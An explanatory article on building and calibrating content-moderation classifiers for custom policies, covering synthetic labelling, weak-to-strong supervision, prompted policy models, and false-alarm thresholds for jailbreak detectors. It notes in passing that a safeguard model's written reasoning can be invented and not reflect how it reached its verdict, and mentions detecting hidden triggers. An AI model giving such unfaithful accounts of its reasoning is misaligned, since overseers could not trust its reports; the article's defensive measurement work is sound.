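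The moderators can easily fix the mistake once they notice it. They add "using bugs in the game itself" to the permitted list, and the pipeline generates new glitch posts with the right label.

Language models' labelling errors tend to follow patterns. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from Llama-3-70B with randomly corrupted labels. The model's mistakes reflected relationships between the categories, and it was much more accurate on some categories than on others.

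Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the difference between the two kinds of error as a formula:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)].

P describes the correct labels, P_S the language model's labels, and P̂ the predictions of the classifier trained on them. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The first term is the language model's bias, which stays the same however many labels the model produces and is part of the permanent error c in a learning curve. The second term, averaged over possible training sets, shrinks as the classifier is trained on more data.

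To test this, they trained small classifiers on labels from the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They also tried replacing some of the 7B model's labels with correct ones. The table gives accuracy.

| Task | Correct labels | 3B labels | 7B labels | 7B, least certain labels replaced | 7B, unstable labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
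| Political stance | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Model labels were nearly as good as correct ones for training a classifier to decide whether a film review was positive. They were much worse for political stance, and for hateful posts the larger model's labels were worse than the smaller one's. As the formula predicts, classifiers trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew.

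Replacing the labels the model was least certain about did little good. A model that has misread a task can be confident in wrong labels, so choosing labels by uncertainty may miss them. Lu and Smith had more success replacing labels that changed when they put different worked examples in the model's prompt. Those labels may depend on how the model interprets the task.

Both labelling models are small by current standards, and a stronger model would misinterpret fewer rules. But even the most capable model couldn't determine which meaning of "exploits" the forum's moderators intended if they never wrote it down.

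### Learning from an imperfect supervisor

A classifier can sometimes do better than the model that labelled its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a way of imitating a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on the results. They then measured how much of the gap the stronger model had closed:

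gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the stronger model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Of their tasks, this is probably the most similar to learning a developer's policy, because the right answer depends on what particular people want.

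Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor only has to bring out what the student has already learned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly suggests that a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% accurate supervisor and reach 75% because the two models have learned different things. A student can correct a misread rule this way only if something it has already learned favours the developer's reading.

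Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes a student inherits. Their theory covers students that are linear in the training labels, such as a linear layer fitted by least squares to a fixed model's activations. In the simplest case, the student's expected squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖².

Here e is the supervisor's error, Pe is the part of it the student can represent, and A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 6 if it can.

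A student trained on enough data mostly filters out random labeling errors because they follow no pattern in the text. But consistently mislabeling posts about glitches as restricted creates a simple pattern that almost any student could represent, so the student would reproduce the mistake in full.

Comparing several generators helps only when they make different mistakes. Each generator's labels equal f + e, where f is the correct answer and e is the generator's error. The labels would be identical if the correct answer were f + h and the error were e − h. Three generators that all restrict glitches would therefore produce the same data whether or not the moderators agreed with them.

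A few labels from the moderators would settle the question. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

The forum's fifty labels might be too few to train a detector, but moderators can use them to find an error that affects hundreds of synthetic labels. If 5% of the synthetic posts are about glitches, a random sample of fifty has a 92% chance of including at least one. If the policy has 25 entries, it would be better to check two posts from each, which covers every entry.

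The mix of examples also matters. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a supervisor trained on data in which some group was rare, such as pictures of cows outside pastures. If the group makes up the same share of the data that the supervisor labels, a student trained on enough of those labels always beats the supervisor. If the share is different, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can vanish even with unlimited labels. Generated data seldom has the same mix as real traffic, so developers who use a model to label it should expect some of this problem. In the paper's experiments, it helped to retrain the student on the examples it was most confident about.

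Later work has closed nearly all of the gap on some tasks by discarding labels that are likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on the supervisor's activations to predict whether each of its labels was correct. The network learned from a labelled dataset of similar questions, and the student then trained only on the labels the network rated highest. In one general-knowledge experiment, training on randomly chosen labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor raised a 13-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7%. Training on the highest-rated labels raised it to 80.9%, and training on correct labels raised it to 81.2%.

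The tasks were general knowledge, mathematics and chess, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's policy. The network also performed worse when the task format changed. It might not detect when the supervisor misreads a rule, because the supervisor's activations may look the same as when it reads the rule correctly.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's 2026 probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got similar results from the pipeline's original labels and from a fine-tuned classifier's scores, but that isn't evidence that either set of labels matches the policy. The classifier was trained on data generated from a constitution, so its scores could reproduce any misreading in that data.

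### Multiplying a few seed examples

A developer may also have a few real messages that a language model can imitate and vary. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed using a few examples of each new jailbreak to update a model's defences quickly. More recent work applies the idea to custom policies.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generated 1,000 training examples for each of four policies, starting from a written rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled seeds. The rules included never revealing an employee's GPS location and giving a set reply when a customer repeats a message three times. GPT-5-mini first listed ways cases can vary. It then picked one, picked a label at random, and wrote an example with that label close to the boundary between labels.

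The table gives accuracy on tests that people labelled. GPT-4.1-nano is the smaller model that Mazza and Levi fine-tuned on the synthetic examples.

| Policy | Seeds | GPT-5-mini, prompted | GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 10 | 94% | 52% | 96% |
| Employee locations | 10 | 87% | 70% | 87% |
| Research plans | 30 | 92% | 52% | 93% |
| Health advice | 20 | 73% | 80% | 89% |

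The small model improved on every policy and matched or beat the model that had written its training data. The tests had only 112 to 200 examples each, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but the 16-point gap on health advice is too large to be chance. The fine-tuned model scored 99% on a synthetic test of the health policy, ten points higher than on the human-labelled one, so testing only on generated text would have overstated its accuracy.

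The ten seeds for the first two policies were unlabeled customer-service conversations on arbitrary topics. They gave the generator examples of what a conversation looks like. The written rules, which are much more precise than "no exploits", defined what violated each policy, so these results don't show that ten examples can define a policy.

Most of the benefit depended on checking the labels. One copy of GPT-5-mini defends the intended label, and two others act as judges for up to two rounds. If both judges accept the label, the example goes into the training set. Otherwise, the generator revises the text and resubmits it until the example is accepted or abandoned. Accuracy on human-labelled examples was 85% with this debate, 58% with no checking and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own work.

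An accuracy of 58% is close to guessing on a balanced test. Moderate random error would mostly have averaged out over 1,000 examples, so the unchecked labels were probably wrong in some consistent way. Such errors would be unsurprising in deliberately borderline examples, where Anthropic also had trouble with generated labels.

Other pipelines use different checks. *SingGuard* expands a small set of seeds for each category and keeps an example only if independent relabelling matches the intended label. *Fence* (2026) pairs a model that writes examples with one that classifies them as real or generated. This makes the text more realistic, but a realistic post about glitches can still have the wrong label.

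Mazza and Levi's debate has a similar limit, because the same model plays every role. In one case, the generator wrote a text explaining how certain vaccine ingredients work and labelled it "no health advice". One judge objected that it was advice, but conceded after the other judge and the defender replied that advice has to recommend something. A hospital's lawyers, who had no part in the debate, might have agreed with the first judge's objection.

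## Classifiers that read the policy or a few examples in their prompt

A prompted classifier might need no training labels because it can read the policy's rules directly. Fifty labelled posts about cheating may not include any about single-player games, but the sentence "Cheating in single-player games is allowed" covers every such post. A model that understands English shouldn't need examples to apply that rule.

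The argument assumes that the moderators can write down what they mean, but OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore released ready-made policies, written as prompts, on six risks to teenagers, such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. The argument also assumes that the model applies the rules it reads, which researchers have tested in some detail.

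### From policy text to verdict

Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models roughly as follows.

1. The developer's policy becomes the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions.
2. The software adds a short instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".
3. The model receives the post and writes out its reasoning. For the ammunition question, it might note that unlimited ammunition is a cheat but that the policy allows cheating in single-player games.
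4. The model gives its verdict, and the software converts the last word into a yes or no.

The model's reasoning can help moderators find a badly worded rule. But OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt, so it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. The one-word verdict also comes without a score, so moderators can't reduce false alarms by moving a threshold, as they could with a probe.

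### How accurately models apply a written policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with the gpt-oss models they came from, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. In the first test, the model reads several policies at once and must give the right verdict on all of them. The other columns give F1 scores on two public datasets.

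| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Accuracy on each policy is higher than the 46% score, because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten and mistakes were independent, about 93% accuracy on each would produce this score.

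Extra training in applying policies raised the smaller model's score from 32.1% to 43.6%, so understanding English isn't enough to apply a policy well. The public datasets are less useful for measuring how well models apply custom rules. On OpenAI's dataset, the safeguard models scored 82.9 when given OpenAI's own policies, while ShieldGemma scored 82.1 without those policies in the Qwen team's tests.

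OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It doesn't publish a learning curve, so we don't know how many labels a trained classifier needs to outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Narrow rules may need far fewer. Mazza and Levi's small model needed only 1,000 synthetic examples to match or beat a prompted GPT-5-mini.

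Another approach is to train a small model to follow any policy. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) started with about 500 handwritten rules, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined these into 40,000 policies and generated conversations to go with them. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, which is easier than judging a long policy as a whole, and DynaGuard learned to judge conversations against the whole policy.

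They also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different mixtures of data. The table gives F1 on WildGuard's test of generic harm and on DynaBench, their own test of custom policies. None of DynaBench's rules were used in training.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| General safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with twice as many examples in the first stage | 74.5 | 71.8 |

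Training on generic harm barely helped the model follow custom rules. Guard models built for fixed categories also did poorly on custom rules. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the policy as a custom category, but it scored 13.1 on DynaBench, compared with 70.1 for a prompted GPT-4o-mini and 73.1 for the largest DynaGuard. DynaGuard needed tens of thousands of labels, but a forum that downloads it needs no training labels of its own.

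The skill doesn't always carry over to other kinds of policy. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from one benchmark to a small guard's training data. The guard's score on that benchmark's test set rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its score on DynaBench improved only slightly.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations. A model has to list every rule that a conversation breaks. At the first level, a policy has an average of 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules. The third has 33 rules, rewritten around fictional concepts that the policy defines. The table gives the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

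| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores also exaggerate how often the models misjudge a rule. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5's first two scores would both correspond to about 96% accuracy on each rule, and the third to about 94%. Most of its drop from the first level to the second could therefore come from having more rules to check. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the implied accuracy falls from 94% to 87%, so exceptions and conditions seem to make it less accurate on each rule.

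Giving gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time solved most of that problem. However, the test also supplied the other parts of the policy that affected each rule, so the model didn't have to find them itself. This method also takes 29 requests per conversation for a 29-rule policy. The forum's policy has only a few rules, so it should be much easier to apply. But a 4% error rate is still far above the 0.1% false-alarm rate that automatic blocking tends to require.

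### What examples in the prompt add

The moderators could also put some labelled posts in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector for chemical-weapons content. They first ran it without examples in the prompt on their synthetic training data and collected the texts it misclassified. They then randomly selected texts shorter than 1,000 tokens from this set, half restricted and half permitted, and added them to the prompt.

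More examples generally improved detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. But with 32 examples, the prompted classifier still did worse than a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to prompting. The fine-tuned classifier's training data came from the constitution's lists, but the published prompt for the version without examples doesn't include them. That prompt refers to "information that could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons" and doesn't specify that data on accessing chemical laboratories is restricted.

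Choosing examples from the model's own mistakes also takes more labels than the 32 that end up in the prompt. If the model is right 90% of the time, finding 32 mistakes takes about 320 labelled examples. The method also tends to select examples with incorrect labels. Suppose 200 of 10,000 synthetic labels are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time will disagree with about 180 of those and with about 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. About 16% of its apparent mistakes are therefore labelling errors, or about five of the 32 examples in the prompt.

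Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and prompted models have improved a great deal since then. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a newer comparison, on images, in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 combinations of an image, a policy and a verdict. The table compares its accuracy with that of prompted models.

| Model | Policies similar to the training policies | New policies |
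|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% |

Training gave the small model a clear advantage on familiar policies, but Gemini 3 Flash did better on new ones without any training on the task. A developer whose rules change often may therefore prefer a strong prompted model. The experiment didn't vary the number of examples in the prompt, so it can't show how much adding examples would help a current model.

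### Tuning on fewer than a hundred examples

Prompt tuning falls between prompting and full fine-tuning. The developer leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a few vectors, which go in front of the text as if they were extra words. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) mostly used ten vectors. For Google's PaLM 62B, each vector has 8,192 numbers, so the developer trains 81,920 numbers, about twenty times as many as for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

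They used "agile" to mean that a small organisation could build a classifier for its own policy in a day. The table compares PaLM with BERT, a much smaller model trained on 24,000 or more labels. The first three rows give F1 and the last two give AUROC.

| What the classifier detects | PaLM, 6 or 12 examples in prompt | PaLM, tuned on 80 | PaLM, tuned on 2,000 | BERT, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
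| Offensive messages | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Offensive messages written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| An offensive reply in a conversation | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hostile comments | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Dismissive comments | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

With 80 examples, PaLM roughly matched or beat BERT on four of the five tasks. But Mozes and colleagues also used up to 500 validation examples to decide which version of each tuned prompt to keep, so these classifiers depended on as many as 580 labels. The tuned models improved considerably between 80 and 2,000 examples, so 80 was well short of the plateau. Model size also affected the results. On the messages written to fool a classifier, the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL scored 0.18 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000.

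Offensive and hostile messages are also close to generic harm. The same paper's task of judging whether a chatbot answered a controversial question neutrally was a better test of learning an unusual rule. PaLM reached an AUROC of 0.96 on it after tuning on 80 examples. The dataset had only 150 examples, so the test set was small.

Other work from the same year also found large gains from the first few dozen labels. In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023), prompt tuning on 50 examples clearly beat a written prompt, and further examples brought only gradual gains. *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) started with five examples of a new safety rule and added the 100 most similar examples from existing rules. This works only if the old labels fit the new rule. For example,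 if the forum has just permitted single-player cheats, the most similar old posts have the wrong labels.

### What a change of policy costs

Suppose the forum has 5,000 labelled posts, of which 1,000 are restricted, including 300 about single-player cheats. If the moderators decide to permit such cheats, the work this change requires depends on the kind of detector they use.

| Method | Work for the moderators | Computation for the change | Computation for each later post |
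|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Rewrite one rule | None | A large model reads the policy and post, and may write out its reasoning |
| Regenerate and retrain | Rewrite one rule and check some new examples | Generate examples, then train | A small classifier reads the post |
| Relabel and retrain | Review up to 1,000 posts | Train | A small classifier or a probe |

Editing the prompt is the quickest way to update a policy. OpenAI says updating a policy with Safety Reasoner takes less time than retraining a classifier, so it often launches a model with strict rules and adjusts them later. Running safety reasoning can take a lot of computation, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. If a new rule covers content that those classifiers don't select, editing the prompt won't be enough.

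A developer who changes one entry in a constitution can replace only the examples for that entry, keep the others and retrain. If the constitution has 100 entries with 700 examples each, the change affects about 700 of the 70,000 examples.

Relabelling takes more of the moderators' time. Since the new rule adds no restrictions, they can skip the 4,000 permitted posts and review only the 1,000 restricted ones, which takes twenty afternoons at fifty posts an afternoon. A prompted model could pick out the restricted posts that seem to be about single-player games. If it selects 350, reviewing them takes seven afternoons, but any post it misses keeps its old label. Relabelling for a stricter rule would take longer, because the moderators would have to search the 4,000 permitted posts for new violations.

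They can't avoid this by adding fifty new posts labelled "permitted". The 300 old ones would still be labelled "restricted", so 86% of the examples of single-player cheating would follow the old rule.

### Does the model follow the policy or its own sense of harm?

If the forum's prompt forbids "exploits" without defining the word, a model trained to avoid harm might flag malicious code but miss ordinary cheats. Critics of prompted classifiers can therefore argue that where a policy is vague, the verdict depends on what the model learned to treat as harmful, and that the forum would have a detector of generic harm that follows the forum's rules only when they are obvious.

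Song and colleagues tested whether models change their verdicts when the policy changes. They paired each of 265 images with an average of 7.55 prompts containing different policies. Nearly every image was restricted under some policies and permitted under others, so a model that judges the image alone can't be right under all of them. For example, a policy for medical education may allow nudity that a family-safe policy blocks.

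The researchers also calculated a score that gives a model credit only for handling such reversals correctly. Out of 100, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 45.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8 and Llama Guard 4 1.6. GPT-5.4's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught about 44% of violations and flagged about 9% of permitted cases, so its main problem was allowing images that the policy in force prohibited. Vague wording can't explain all of the errors, because the researchers could turn every policy into a rule for a computer to execute. The models may have misread some images, but people given the same task were right 89% of the time.

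Sharma and colleagues found related evidence when they fine-tuned classifiers from different versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The version without safety training was the best starting point. They suggest that safety training creates a notion of harm that conflicts with the policy. But further training the model only to be helpful also made it a worse starting point than the original version, so other effects of training may be involved.

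There is also evidence that models can learn to put the policy first. Song and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks the image and the other permits it. Part of the penalty for each pair is

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂)).

Here s₁ is the model's score for "violation" under the policy that blocks the image, s₂ is its score under the policy that permits it, and m is the gap the developer wants between them. A model that gives a shocking image the same high score under both policies gets the full penalty, m. After training, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 70.4 for reversals under new policies, up from zero before training.

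In SafePyramid, many mistakes on independent rules came from misreading the text. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had denied, or attributed to someone else, as if the chatbot had endorsed it. The low scores on fictional concepts were probably due partly to the amount of work involved, because those policies were the longest and setting GPT-5.5 to reason for longer raised its average score for near-complete lists by 14.5 points. The low scores could also mean that models rely on familiar ideas of harm.

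None of this work directly tests vague policy wording. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from their training data, and Zhang and colleagues removed conversations that reviewers found ambiguous. A benchmark needs clear right answers, which a forum's policy may not provide.

The forum can check for itself whether the model follows the policy by giving it the same posts twice, once with a rule that forbids cheating and once with a rule that allows it. If the model flags a post about cheating both times, and no other rule applies, it probably isn't following the policy on that post. This check needs no labels, but it can't show whether the moderators meant "exploits" to include glitches.

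The moderators still have to label some posts to check the model's verdicts against their own. When they disagree with the model, they can rewrite the rule or add the post to the prompt as an example. They then need different labelled posts to measure the model's accuracy, because they have already adjusted the prompt to fit the first set.

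## Setting the alarm threshold and holding it on new data

With fifty new labeled posts, half of them restricted, the moderators could estimate roughly how well their detector ranks posts. AUROC compares every restricted post with every permitted one, so fifty labels give 625 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because each post appears in 25 of them, but if the true AUROC is 0.95, the estimate will usually be within about 0.06 of it.

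The same posts are almost useless for deciding whether the detector can remove posts automatically. The moderators would have to choose a threshold for removal, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold depends on the few permitted posts with the highest scores. Detectors with false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 2% would both probably flag none of the 25 permitted posts.

### The rule of three

Suppose the true false-alarm rate is p, and the moderators run the detector on n permitted posts drawn at random from the forum. The chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have given this result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

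(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, or 3.0, and p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 permitted posts with no false alarms, and showing a rate below 0.05% takes about 6,000. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested five probes for harmful requests on 250 harmless prompts, and three of the probes flagged none of them. The rule puts the false-alarm rates of those three below 1.2%. The paper's own interval runs slightly higher, up to 1.5%, which is 15 times the rate that automatic blocking tends to allow.

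In practice, 3,000 posts are too few, because even a good detector will probably flag at least one of them. The table shows how many posts the moderators need if they accept some false alarms, and how often a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% would pass.

| False alarms accepted | Permitted posts needed to show 0.1% | Chance that the detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
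| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

Nearly all the forum's traffic is permitted, so the moderators can run the detector on unlabelled posts and read only the ones it flags, rather than 17,000 posts.

They can also use such posts to choose the threshold. If they set it at the highest score among n permitted posts that played no part in training, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds p is again at most (1 − p)^n. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more general guarantee, which also holds when some calibration examples score above the threshold, but it is much looser at low rates. A margin of error of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would require about 1.8 million safe examples. Neither guarantee limits how many restricted inputs the detector misses.

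Measuring misses takes fewer examples, but they are harder to find. By the same formula, a detector that catches all 29 restricted posts in a test set has a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. If one post in 10,000 is restricted, a random sample would need about 290,000 posts to include 29 restricted ones. So the moderators would have to search for violations or write some, and neither method gives a random sample of what users post.

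Wrong labels also limit how low the measured miss rate can go. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a check of a large set of paired harmful and harmless requests that flagged 5.26% of the pairs as possibly mislabeled. In most of these pairs, the "harmful" request seemed too mild or unclear.

### When restricted inputs are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is restricted, and a detector catches 90% of restricted inputs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A million inputs then include 100 restricted ones, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 permitted inputs, so only 90 of its 1,090 alarms, about 8%, are right. In general,

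share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f),

where r is the restricted share of the traffic, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Restricted inputs | Correct alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
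| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

On a test set where half the examples are restricted, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Published tests often have roughly this mix, so their precision and F1 scores can be far higher than those on real traffic.

Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm does. A human reviewer may find it worthwhile to check twelve alarms to find one real violation. If the detector blocks automatically, eleven of every twelve blocked users did nothing wrong. When one input in 10,000 is restricted, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing that a detector meets that rate takes at least 33,000 permitted examples.

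### How Anthropic set its thresholds

Anthropic has calibrated its classifiers largely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on WildChat conversations with several turns
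- at most 5% false alarms on WildChat conversations with a single turn
- at most 5 points of extra false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The resulting system added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The drop from the prototype's 44% can't be attributed to better calibration alone, because the constitution and the classifiers had also changed.

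An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the chemistry exam questions described earlier, but Sharma and colleagues compared sizes at thresholds where every classifier caught only 20% of attacks. The advantage might be smaller at thresholds that catch most attacks.

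Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later used a stricter target, setting thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat. When they calibrated the older design of separate input and output classifiers this way, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. A single classifier that read each reply together with the user's messages refused 0.038%. Their final system, whose first stage is a probe, flagged 0.05%.

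Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Much of that drop may come from the stricter calibration, since the older design also reached 0.073%. The constitution and the guarded models also differed between the two systems.

### Moving a threshold to new data

In Anthropic's case, production traffic produced fewer alarms than the calibration data, but developers can't count on this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks, using 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. They set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then tested the probes on prompts from real users in ToxicChat and WildChat. The last two columns give the average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack after the researchers reset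 the thresholds on ToxicChat.

| Guarded model | False alarms on ToxicChat | False alarms on WildChat | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% false-alarm target | Attacks caught, 1% false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20% | 23% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 12% | 17% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | 17% | 26% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 15% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

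The false-alarm rates were two to five times the 5% target. The small size of Tehabsim and colleagues' calibration set, 200 Dolly prompts, doesn't explain the gap. When they calibrated another detector on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms on real users' prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. The probes had also trained on other Dolly prompts, which may partly explain why the Dolly calibration prompts scored so low.

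Resetting the threshold on real traffic takes few labels because it needs no restricted examples. The reset brought false alarms close to the target, but detection fell because the earlier high rates had depended on flagging too many harmless prompts. At a 1% false-alarm target, the probes caught only 19% to 42% of attacks, even though their average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.95.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found similar problems with probes trained on 450 prompts. The probes falsely flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold can also be too high for new data. One that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training dataset caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another dataset, where scores were lower overall.

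The rule of three doesn't apply when new inputs come from a different source than the tested ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) calibrated a text-similarity detector that raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two AI models. By the rule, its false-alarm rate should have been below 1.6%. But it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's on new legitimate tasks with different request templates and source formats. The strict threshold also cut detection for the first model from 11 of 19 real cases to one.

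Even a change in what users ask for can change how often a detector flags prompts. A detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) flagged no coding or mathematics prompts but between 3% and 6% of general instructions. A company that calibrated it on programmers' questions would see more flags than expected when it launched a general chatbot.

The detector may still work after such a change. *SpecGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers in language models, kept a clear signal on chat, mathematics, code and summaries, although the signal's normal level differed between them. In such cases, a developer needs only a new threshold. The problem is harder when the scores of permitted and restricted inputs overlap so much that no threshold works.

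### Near-identical pairs

Schwarz tested this with 450 pairs of requests about the same topics. In each pair, one request is harmful and the other asks for legitimate help in similar terms, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. Schwarz trained the main probes on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, then used another 200 requests to choose a layer and set a threshold that caught about 95% of harmful requests.

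With these 400 labels, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test and flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words innocently. But on the main set of 70 pairs, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless twins.

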